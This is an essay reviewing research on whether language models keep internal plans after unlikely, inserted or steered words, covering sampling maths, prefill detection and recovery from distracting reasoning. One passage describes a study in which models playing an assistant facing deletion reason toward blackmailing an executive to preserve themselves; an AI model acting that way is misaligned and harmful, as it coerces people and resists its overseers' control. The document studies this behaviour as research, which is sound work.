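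A similar test with "is" and "are" shows that changing the earlier word doesn't guarantee the new target. Maar and colleagues gave Gemma3 27B subtraction problems whose answer was 1 or 3, and steered it towards the other answer. When the right answer was 1, the model changed its verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never wrote "3". When the right answer was 3, it changed its verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and its number to "1" in 9.0%.

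Despite those low averages, steering worked well on one problem, about seven keys, four of them lost. It led the model to write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. If this problem was one of the ten test problems for that answer, it accounts for almost all of the average effect on the verb.

### When the wrong word is already in the text

In the experiments with articles and verbs, Hanna and Ameisen also tested a departure in the text directly. They supplied the wrong word without changing the model's internal target, then let the model continue. The word conflicted with what the model should have been about to write, as an unlucky sample might.

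After the wrong article, the best models still wrote the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases, producing phrases such as "a accountant". They would almost never have written that exact word by chance, so they seem to have kept to their original plan. The other cases aren't necessarily failures, because a model that has to continue from "a" could write "bookkeeper", which is a good answer and arguably better replanning than keeping "accountant".

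There is no such alternative with "is" and "are", because the problem has only one right answer. When given the wrong verb, the smaller Qwen-3 models still wrote the correct number almost every time, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models wrote the correct number much less often. After "is", they tended to write "1" even when more than one animal remained.

The larger models therefore replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one that agreed with a word they hadn't chosen. The sensitivity to grammar that helps them choose the right verb in advance also makes them more likely to answer incorrectly when the verb is wrong. Their internal representation of the right number no longer determined what they wrote, but it may still have been present.

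Unlike Qwen-3, Gemma3 27B kept its answer after a word that didn't fit it. To check their steering result, Maar and colleagues typed "is" into the text themselves, and the model never went on to write "1". They concluded that steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb, but the check is also evidence that a plan can persist after a departure. The prompts may explain part of the difference between the models. Maar and colleagues asked directly how many keys were left, whereas Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 repeat and complete a sentence, a task in which grammar may matter more than arithmetic.

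## What an unlikely sampled word does to the expected ending

A sampler can put a badly fitting word into the text without anyone intervening.

Suppose a model has written "His hunger was" and would now end the line with "rabbit" 70% of the time and "habit" 30% of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The sampler then draws "a". That suits "habit", as in "His hunger was a dreadful habit", but the model usually reaches "rabbit" through "like a starving". Let "a" come next in 5% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 60% of the lines that end in "habit". Out of 1,000 sampled lines, the counts would be:

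| Line ends in | All lines | Lines in which "a" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | 700 | 35 |
| "habit" | 300 | 180 |

Once the sampler has drawn "a", only the 215 lines in the last column are still possible, and 35 of them end in "rabbit". In symbols, with "His hunger was" already written,

P(rabbit | a) = P(rabbit) · P(a | rabbit) / P(a) = 0.7 × 0.05 / 0.215 ≈ 0.16.

"Rabbit" has fallen from 0.7 to about 0.16, and "habit" has risen to about 0.84.

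### Why the shift is no evidence of replanning

This is Bayes' rule again, but unlike Yan and colleagues' account of drifting targets, it assumes nothing about what the network computes internally. Any model that writes one token after another gives each complete line a probability by the *chain rule*, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

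These products determine how often each ending occurs, both overall and after "a". A table of next-word probabilities for every possible opening could reproduce the model's lines exactly. The table has no internal target, but sampling "a" would change its expected ending by the same amount. A changed ending after an unlikely word is therefore not evidence that a model has replanned.

The calculation doesn't predict how a real model will behave, either. The 5% figure is low because this invented model seldom ends a line on "rabbit" after sampling "a". Another model might do so often, with lines such as "His hunger was a match for any rabbit". If it still ended on "rabbit" 70% of the time after "a", then "a" would be equally common in both kinds of line, and sampling it wouldn't change the odds of either ending. By the chain rule, a word is guaranteed to shift those odds only when it is more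 common before one ending than the other, and that depends on the model.

The probability of "rabbit", averaged over every possible next word, has to stay at 70%. This rule limits how far a likely word can shift it. If a word has a 90% chance of coming next, sampling it must leave "rabbit" between 67% and 78%. A word with a 1% chance could leave it anywhere from 0% to 100%. The larger the shift, the less likely the word has to be, but an unlikely word may shift the probability very little. "Akin" would be a surprising word after "His hunger was", but the line could still end in "rabbit", as in "akin to a starving rabbit". In the example, "a" fits "rabbit" badly but isn't rare, since it comes next 21.5% of the time.

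The network's state after "His hunger was" is also identical in all 1,000 lines, because the text is identical. The words sampled later determine the ending, so the model has not already been randomly committed to "rabbit" in 700 lines and "habit" in the rest. If the stored target is "rabbit", ordinary sampling ends 300 of these lines differently, so departures are easy to collect. An experimenter can also type "a" instead of waiting for the sampler to draw it, since the network computes the same thing either way.

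To find out whether the model has replanned, an experimenter would have to measure its target ending at positions after the unlikely word, then change that target and see whether the ending the model writes changes too.

Counting completions is still a useful way to study what a model expects. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) applied this method to sentences whose grammar is ambiguous at first, measuring how strongly a model expected each reading by the share of completions that fitted it. Clarifying cues often increased the share that fitted the correct reading. The study concluded that models can track several readings in parallel. This is a fair description of their output, but a model that settled on a reading only when the next word required one could produce the same mixture of completions.

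### How often one token changes the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured these shifts by *resampling*, or generating many continuations from the same point to estimate how likely each outcome is. They had GPT-3.5 write an answer. At each token position in it, they tried up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

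A *forking token* is one where exchanging it for another probable token greatly changes the outcome. In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia". The expected answer then abruptly changed to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967.

At other forks, the choice of token looked trivial. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket and $504 if it wrote "by". Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely one at the start.

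| Task | Answers with a sudden change | Average chance of avoiding a fork |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step factual questions | 32% | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice maths | 30% | 0.33 |
| Maths word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |
| Coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |

The middle column shows how many answers had a jump in expected outcome somewhere in the text the model wrote. The last column estimates the chance of generating the whole text without sampling an alternative that would shift the outcome by the equivalent of moving about 42 percentage points of probability from one answer to another.

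These measures differed widely in the coin task. None of its answers changed course along the way, but the model had only a one in five chance of avoiding every token that would have changed the expected answer. A text can therefore look settled just because the model didn't happen to sample one of those tokens.

Story writing is the closest of these tasks to a planned couplet. The model received an opening sentence and two possible endings and had to finish with one of them, so the endings were alternatives much like "rabbit" and "habit". The expected ending rarely changed abruptly over the course of the written story, but the chance of avoiding a fork was still only 0.27.

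These chances may be too low. The paper's formula weights each sampled continuation by its probability, although sampling already makes probable continuations appear more often. One long continuation can be thousands of times more probable than another. If the researchers applied the formula as written, one or two of the 30 samples could dominate an estimate, and random differences between samples could look like forks.

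The printed formula for the chance of avoiding a fork also seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts the product of the risks at each token from 1, which would give values close to 1 for long texts. The reported values fall as the text gets longer, so the researchers presumably used the standard formula, which multiplies the chances of avoiding a fork at each token.

The 5% threshold is a bigger limitation for this section's question. Bigelow and colleagues deliberately left out strange tokens because they wanted to study ones a model is likely to sample. They show that fairly ordinary choices can redirect an answer, but not what happens after a really unlikely word.

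They speculate that a language model might change its story to fit an unlikely sampled word. A person telling a story about Billy waking up in a hotel might accidentally say "hole", but would be unlikely to change the story to match. They suggest this difference may arise because people plan what they say to some degree, while models decide as they go.

The forks aren't stronger evidence for this explanation than for others, because a model that planned a story about a hotel and then replanned to suit "hole" would produce the same fork as a model that never planned. The researchers also used only GPT-3.5's text and token probabilities, so they couldn't check for an internal plan.

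### Whether removed sentences come back

Written reasoning offers more evidence about departures from a plan. But a model can reread an idea it has written down, unlike a hidden target, so the idea can persist in the text without a separate internal plan.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences of reasoning from four publicly available models. Each model played an AI assistant at a fictional company that planned to delete it that afternoon. Company emails revealed that the executive in charge was having an affair. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

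Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may express the same idea later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and called the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the decision. Important planning statements, such as one proposing an email that threatened to expose the affair, were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

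The emails stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could have worked out the same plan again from them after the first was removed. The plan's return therefore does not show that it persisted.

The researchers also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in another run. For comparison, they sampled candidate sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These sampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely, while the effects of the other sentences clustered near zero.

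The difference in effect must come from what the sentences say and how well they fit, not from models giving more weight to their own words, because a sampled sentence would have had the same effect if the researchers had typed it in by hand. A sentence sampled in place follows naturally from the reasoning before it, and it may also contain more than the intended doubt, such as a specific reason not to send the email.

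Handwritten sentences and sentences sampled in place differed less in their immediate effects than in their effects on the final outcome. In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of handwritten sentences changed the plan in the text right around them, compared with 67.4% of sampled ones. The gap was larger for sentences with no immediate effect, which made up 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the sampled ones. Since the handwritten sentences barely changed the final outcome, the models may often have departed from the plan briefly and then returned to blackmail.

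An unlikely insertion can therefore have little lasting effect, even though the chain rule allows for a large one. This finding is hard to extend to a stray word in a couplet, because a model can continue its argument as if a whole inserted sentence weren't there, but after "His hunger was a", it has to continue the phrase that "a" began.

Another of their experiments tested how much influence the written words have on their own. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of the reasoning.

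The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The reasoning text continued to push the model towards the wrong answer after the hint was removed. In a couplet, words written to lead up to "rabbit" might similarly make that ending more likely after a stray word, even if the model no longer used the target stored at the line break.

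### Alternatives that exist before the draw

An unlikely word may be less disruptive if the model has already worked out another way to finish. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in small models they had trained.

They first trained a second network to compress groups of activations into a limited set of codes. They then measured the *mutual information* between two codes, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

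I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the codes are independent.

One study measured how far ahead a model computes by comparing two codes, one made from the model's activations over the whole prompt and the other from its state just before each token it then wrote. With an artificial grammar in which tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, the prompt code shared only about a fifth as much information with the state ten tokens later as with the state before the first token.

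Information lasted longer in a path-finding task. The prompt listed the links in a small network of nodes, and the model had to write a route from a start node to a goal. When the route had two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt code shared more information with the model's state before the second of these nodes than before the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

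But the prompt code also includes activations from early layers, which mostly represent the prompt itself. Later positions can also attend to the prompt, so they may share information with the code even if the model didn't choose the later nodes in advance. The range of this shared information is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the model plans.

The test for alternatives has a better control. Each network contained two correct routes and an incorrect decoy that did not overlap with either. After the model wrote one correct route, the researchers compared how much information the prompt code shared with the other correct route and with the decoy. For models trained the usual way, to predict one token at a time, the ratio was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on longer ones. It also stayed above 1 for models trained to predict several tokens at once.

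Because the prompt describes the decoy as well, these ratios suggest that the model had picked out the unused correct route before it wrote anything. If the sampler drew the first node of that route, the model might be able to follow it without searching again. Haiku's representation of "habit" alongside "rabbit" could help it in the same way.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't test this by forcing the model onto the other route. They also didn't change any activations, so the model may not have used the information they found. The ratio was much smaller on longer routes, which suggests that alternatives become harder to represent as the task gets harder. Accuracy also fell, from 92% to 60% for the models trained on one token at a time.

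### Measuring a model around a departure

A limited search found no experiment that samples or forces a word mid-line and then reads or changes the model's rhyme target at later positions. The closest measurements of a model's internal state around a sampled word come from studies of written reasoning.

*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combined resampling with steering in Llama-3.2 3B. In the main example, the model had to work out the profit or loss on a book that cost 25.00 and sold for 25.75. It was likely to give the right answer, a 3% profit, until it wrote that it would "calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the expected answer shifted sharply to a 3% loss, which the model eventually gave.

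The model could still have reached the right answer after "Loss". It defined the loss as the cost minus the selling price, which gives −0.75, a negative loss that it should have interpreted as a profit.

The researchers tried steering the model towards the right answer from each position in its reasoning, using the difference between its average activations in texts that reached that answer and in texts that reached a different one. Steering was fairly successful until "loss", then its success dropped to nearly zero. The scoring doesn't explain this drop, because it counted only improvement over the unsteered model, and there was more room for improvement after "loss", when the right answer had become very unlikely.

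The same steering became much less effective after one sampled word, but this doesn't show that the model had replaced an internal answer. The word "Loss" remained in the text, where later positions could still attend to it. The steering direction also came from near the end of the texts, where the answer had probably already appeared, so it may have captured the wording of the answer better than a plan to reach it. Zur and colleagues tested steering on only four questions.

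They also trained simple classifiers to predict the expected mix of answers from the activations at each token. On ten questions, classifiers using Llama's own activations had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for classifiers using the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, on the same text. Llama's activations may therefore contain information about its upcoming answer that is hard to infer from the words alone. Alternatively, Llama might represent the text in a form that suits the classifier better.

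Even a perfect classifier of this kind couldn't show that a model had replanned. It predicts the expected outcome, and the chain rule guarantees that some words will change that outcome. Its prediction would change at those words whether or not the model had a target.

The closest experiment on rhymes used steering to produce the unlikely word. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, gave Gemma 2 2B the first three lines of a poem. At the line break, he suppressed the original rhyme's features and injected one for "around", then let the model write the fourth line. That line began with "around" in 703 of 720 steered samples and in none of the 720 unsteered ones. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts strangely but keeps the poem's rhyme with "about".

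The odd opening didn't clearly make lines more likely to end with a similar sound. Among lines that didn't end in "around" itself, 17 unsteered lines and 23 steered ones ended in a word that rhymes with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jacopin also reports that steering prevented the model from reaching this rhyme naturally, with 20 such lines before steering and none after. But his strictest count excludes every line that contains "around". Almost all the steered lines began with that word, so very few could have qualified.

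The effect on the original rhyme was less clear. When he injected "around" without suppressing the original rhyme's features, the number of lines that kept the rhyme fell from 220 to 164 out of 720, but the direction of the change varied between the four poems.

These lines show that a model can write an unexpected opening and still find the rhyme. They don't show that a stored target survived, because Gemma 2 2B doesn't appear to keep one at the line break. Jacopin replaced the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed up to that point only in its last rhyme word. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so it probably found its rhyme by rereading the earlier lines. The steering also changed the state at the line break, whereas an unlikely token sampled mid-line would leave that state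 unchanged.

Gemma-3-27B would be a better model for a direct test, because Ma and Rui found that it uses rhyme information stored at the line break. Testing whether the model stops using its old target after an unlikely word would be easier than looking for a new target, because it is unclear where in the second line a new one would form.

An experimenter could let the model write half a line, force either an expected word or an unlikely one, and then replace the stored state at the line break with the state for a different rhyme. If swapping the state often changed the ending after expected words but rarely did after unlikely ones, the unlikely words would have weakened the old target's influence. If the swap had little effect in either case, it might have come too late in the line to reveal a difference, and the experimenter would have to rule that out by testing earlier positions.

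The result might also depend on how the model was trained. Hanna and Ameisen cite a suggestion that ordinary pretraining gives models little incentive to plan, because they learn from text that already contains the correct next word. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" by predicting "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from the words it sampled, including the bad ones. Models with a lot of this training may therefore handle an unlikely word differently from the small pretrained models that Jacopin tested.

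## Whether models detect and recover from words they did not choose

When Hanna and Ameisen typed "a" where "an" belonged, Qwen-3 sometimes wrote "accountant" anyway. This doesn't show whether the model detected the wrong article, since it could have written "accountant" either way.

A model *detects* a departure if its activations distinguish the altered text from text it would have written. It *recovers* if it returns to its original target or finds a good alternative. In the couplet, a model could detect that "vanished" was an unlikely word and still write a broken line. It could also reach "rabbit" without detecting the departure, just by predicting each word from the text so far.

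Researchers have tested both detection and recovery by placing words in a model's turn, inserting passages into its reasoning, or steering it continuously while it writes.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models detect a single word they did not choose. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically called it an accident.

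A model could answer correctly by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by comparing "bread" with the prediction it had stored before the word appeared. It could also compare "vanished" with an earlier target to detect that the word doesn't fit a plan to end on "rabbit".

To find out whether earlier activations mattered, Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words. He recorded the activations just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for 100 other words. He repeated the conversation, adding the "bread" vector to the activations over the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text was the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident. It sometimes made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind.

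Lindsey injected an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Injecting the matching word later, over the question about whether the model had meant the prefilled word, didn't produce a similar drop. The concept had to be present before the prefilled word to have that effect.

Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs at each setting and measured the *apology rate*, the share of replies that disowned the word. The paper gives these rates only in charts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in apology rate, and many other Claude models showed some effect. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different experiment, in which Opus 4 and 4.1 had to detect an injected concept and name it.

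The smaller effects are weak evidence. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest drop across all the layers and the five steering strengths he tried. With 50 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the largest of many measured drops could be substantial by chance. The result for Opus 4.1 is more convincing because the drop was concentrated in a particular range of layers.

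The scoring also makes the injection look more effective, because Lindsey didn't count a response as an apology if the model claimed the word as its own and then took the claim back. The model did this in the published "bread" example, where it recognised that its own explanation was bizarre.

### A stored target or an altered sentence

The experiment shows that earlier activations affect the answer, but those activations may not represent an intention. Lindsey injected "bread" over the sentence itself, so a model that reread the sentence would also have detected "bread" there. The model could still copy the sentence word for word, so the injection hadn't replaced the text, but it could have changed what the sentence seemed to be about.

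A cleaner test would leave the sentence unchanged and alter only the position just before the reply, where the model predicts its first word. If the model then accepted "bread", the stored prediction would be a more likely explanation than a reinterpretation of the sentence.

The haggis experiment has a similar ambiguity, because Asvin G. and Lindsey overwrote the whole stored prompt, which could hold both the question and the model's choice of food. They had also told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written its opening, and that an abrupt change of style would be a clue. But style can't explain why the overwrite changed the model's verdict, since the answer was the same.

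Lindsey suggests that particular attention heads could make the comparison, with the query representing the word that appeared and the key representing the word the model had been about to write. A poor match would indicate that the text had departed from the model's plan. This is still a hypothesis, because he didn't identify such heads in these models.

Others question whether this kind of detection means that a model represents its own internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injected concepts accurately but raises the possibility that they are only detecting and reporting an irregularity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept behind it. The models tended to name common, concrete things instead.

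A general alarm doesn't explain the prefill result well, because the effect depended on the injected concept matching the word. A surprise signal could explain it, since "bread" is less surprising when a related concept is already active. That would be a serious objection to the claim that models know their own intentions, but it matters less for replanning, because even a simple surprise signal could lead a model to look for another ending.

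### How often models detect a prefill

Lindsey asked his models directly whether a word was an accident. Wang and colleagues, who studied prefills, worded the question in different ways. In their default prompt, they explained that someone might have inserted text into the model's earlier turns. In another, they left out this explanation and asked only whether the model had written every word. They compared eight models using the prompt that produced the best performance.

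In tests, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of prefills that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms. It missed the rest even though their content gave it a clue that an ordinary stray word wouldn't. An earlier post, *Prefill awareness* by Africa, Souly and colleagues, described the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets. It also reported that models rarely mentioned tampering spontaneously during normal conversation.

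A model might still detect a departure without mentioning it. But these results make it unsafe to assume that a model that can report a signal when asked will also use it while writing.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a related problem in a replication of the injected-concept experiment on an open Qwen model. Whether the model tended to answer yes or no depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. A change in its answer is therefore clearer evidence when the wording stays fixed, as it did in Lindsey's comparison.

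### Identifying bad reasoning and escaping it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detection and recovery on the same passages. They mainly used DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions came from five sets covering maths, science and programming.

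They used four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: passages that rambled without giving any information about the problem, solved an unrelated question, solved a slightly altered version of the question, or attempted the right question but reached a wrong answer.

In the detection test, models read a question and a passage, then judged whether the passage was helpful. The wording of the test varied with the type of passage. For example, models sometimes had to say whether the passage solved the given question or a different one. Most models did well except on wrong solutions, which they could identify only by checking the work. Large models identified unrelated reasoning almost perfectly.

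In the recovery test, the models continued from the same passages, placed at the start of their own reasoning. Every type of passage reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. The models could identify unrelated reasoning when asked about it, but often continued it when it appeared in their own turn.

Yang and colleagues also inspected 30 successes and 30 failures by hand, all from the 70B model with the first 10% of an unrelated passage inserted. In 16 of the successes, the model detected during its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In one of these, it wrote, "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry." In nine others, it returned to the original question only when it wrote its final response, and in the remaining five it got the answer right by chance.

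In 28 of the 30 failures, the model continued with the unrelated reasoning. It stopped to reconsider its work at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check steps within that reasoning. A model can therefore write something like "wait" without having detected that its reasoning is unrelated.

This pattern may explain why surprise alone doesn't help much. R1-Distill models had written the unrelated passages themselves, so after roughly the first sentence, each new sentence would have followed naturally from the one before. A signal based on how much each word differed from the model's latest prediction would soon fade. To detect that the passage was unrelated, the model would have to compare it with the original question.

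Telling the models to look for mistakes changed their accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for complete passages about altered questions, but accuracy in these cases still reached at most about half its normal level. For the other passages, the phrase raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points.

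*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction is models' failure to monitor their reasoning while it is under way. Its experiments generated more than 27,000 continuations from altered reasoning, using four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Inserted expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from mistaken paths, so they could respond to a warning.

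This is compatible with the high detection scores that Yang and colleagues found, because they measured detection in a separate task with a pointed question. But monitoring can't be the whole problem, because the models in the newer study solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of an error was known.

### Size, training and who wrote the passage

Larger models don't necessarily recover better. After the first 10% of an unrelated passage, the smallest R1-Distill model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other model families, but it weakened as the passages got longer, and size made little difference with complete passages.

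In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For questions a model could already solve, they kept some of its correct reasoning, then added a phrase suggesting a pause for thought, followed by the first 20% of its reasoning on a different question. They counted a model as recovering if it still reached the right answer to the original question.

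On questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered an average of 74.9% of the time in maths and 59.1% in coding. AM-Thinking-32B, the best model on the maths benchmarks, recovered only 33.4% of the time in maths, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

In the Qwen3 models, recovery in maths fell from 98.4% at 1.7B to 85.9% at 8B and 71.8% at 32B. But in the R1-distilled Qwen models, it rose from 60.6% at 1.5B to 73.5% at 7B, then fell slightly to 69.8% at 32B. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the differences.

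Training seems to matter more. Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on correct solutions from different teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those of two other models, despite similar benchmark scores. They apparently learned the teacher's weakness from its style of reasoning, since its solutions contained no wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning then improved these students' recovery by 15.3% to 28.9%, while their benchmark scores improved by 5.4% to 7.6%. This fits the idea that a model learns to handle bad words by having to continue from bad words of its own. Li and Goyal suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it separately. They also chose students with poor recovery, which left plenty of room for improvement.

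The distracting passages disrupted the models because their content was misleading, and it made little difference who had written them. When Li and Goyal took the passages from other models, the average recovery rate in maths was 74.4%, almost the same as with passages from the model itself. When the inserted passage was correct reasoning from a stronger model, every model still solved at least 98% of the questions it could solve alone.

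These results come from open models because researchers had to insert text into the models' reasoning. Yang and colleagues couldn't run their test on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the providers didn't give users access to the reasoning. The findings may not hold for newer models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

### A kept plan or a reread question

The original question stayed in the prompt in both studies, so a model could have recovered just by rereading it. Yang and colleagues inserted their passages before the model had written any reasoning, so it had little chance to develop a plan beyond any it formed while processing the question.

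Li and Goyal varied how much of its own solution the model had written before the distraction. They also repeated the test while preserving the opening paragraph of its reasoning, where models tend to restate the question. These are the averages across the 15 models, calculated from their maths results:

| Share of the solution written before the distraction | Recovery in the main test | Recovery with the opening preserved |
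|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 85% |
| 20% | 77% | 87% |
| 40% | 80% | 89% |
| 60% | 81% | 91% |
| 80% | 81% | 79% |

The biggest improvement in the main test came between 0% and 20%. Li and Goyal conclude that restating the question is critical because it anchors the later reasoning. The second set of results seems to support them, since recovery from a distraction at the start rose from 56% to 85% when the opening was preserved.

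However, recovery rose by about 10 percentage points in three of the later rows, where preserving the opening paragraph should have changed nothing. By the time a model had written 20% of its solution, its text should already have included that paragraph. With 200 questions per model, such a consistent rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The second test may have differed from the first in some other way, so the benefit of the opening paragraph is uncertain.

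If the restated question helps, it may do so because it is visible text that the model can attend to, closer to the distraction than the prompt is, rather than because it preserves a hidden target. Later in the solution, the text also contains intermediate results and perhaps the answer itself.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested recovery by corrupting one step of correct solutions, cutting off everything after it and making the model continue. In 27% of continuations, the model corrected the error. In others, it reached the right answer without correcting the error, which the paper calls *silent bypass*. Continuations that used the corrupted step were more likely to end with a wrong answer.

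In silent bypass, the model recovers without saying that it detected the change. According to the paper, if the right answer survives the change, the written reasoning didn't determine it. The model could have stored the answer internally before the corrupted step, or it could have worked the answer out again from the question and the earlier, uncorrupted steps, which were still in the text.

All these tests score the final answer, which is the same whether the model returned to its old plan or made a new one. A better test would use questions that a model can solve by two methods, much as a couplet can end on several possible rhymes. An experimenter could insert a distraction after the model's activations predict which method it will use but before the text reveals it, then check whether the model returns to that method more often than it chooses it in fresh attempts.

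### Returning to the topic while steering continues

Inserting a passage into the text disturbs the model once, whereas McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed models throughout their answers in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while strengthening an unrelated feature at every token the model generated. They tuned the strength so that a model's first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average.

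In one example, the steered feature related to body positions. Llama-3.3-70B began its answer about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, this time mostly on the right subject. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 and the second at 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to a law of optics, so the model hadn't fully recovered from the steering.

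Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved in about half of those cases, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models (2 to 27 billion parameters). Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

The larger model did better here, unlike in the tests with short unrelated passages. But McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. They also counted only restarts that the model announced, so a model that returned to the topic without saying so would not have counted as recovering.

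#### What triggers a restart

To test whether the off-topic text alone could trigger a restart, the researchers placed it at the start of an unsteered model's answer. This part of the study is the closest to an ordinary departure in the text, because it doesn't directly change the model's activations. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's.

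Multiplying these rates gives a recovery rate of roughly 7% to 13% without steering and 1% to 1.5% with it. The text alone can therefore trigger a correction, so we don't need to assume that Llama detected the altered activations. Continued steering makes correction harder.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They found 26 that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features didn't reduce it. The quality of the first attempt hardly changed, so these features seem to contribute to the restart itself.

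It is less clear that they detect a departure. About half were more active on off-topic text, and the rest tended to be less active. Some appeared to relate to conversation structure or to repairs, so they may help the model write a correction after something else has detected the problem. Most restarts also still happened without them.

#### What keeps the model on topic

After a restart, the new on-topic words could themselves make further on-topic words more likely. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length and let it continue. This improved its answers, but the model's own corrections improved them 2.1 times as much. The on-topic words therefore explain roughly half of the improvement.

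The researchers attribute the rest to sustained resistance to the steering, but there may be simpler explanations. Natural corrections come only from answers in which the model restarted, and the steering may have been less effective in those answers from the beginning. A natural correction also leaves the failed attempt and an admission of error in the text, which could discourage the model from returning to the unwanted topic. An on-topic opening without these cues would be a weaker comparison.

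The resistance also does not show that the model kept its original target. The researchers steered the answer's tokens, so the model could keep referring back to an undisturbed stored copy of the question. Replacing that copy after the restart, as in the haggis experiment, would show whether the model still relied on it.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it went off topic increased restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%, but still only about half of restarts succeeded. Training the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often without making its corrections more successful. It learned to write corrections, but apparently not to recognize when it needed one or how to carry it out.
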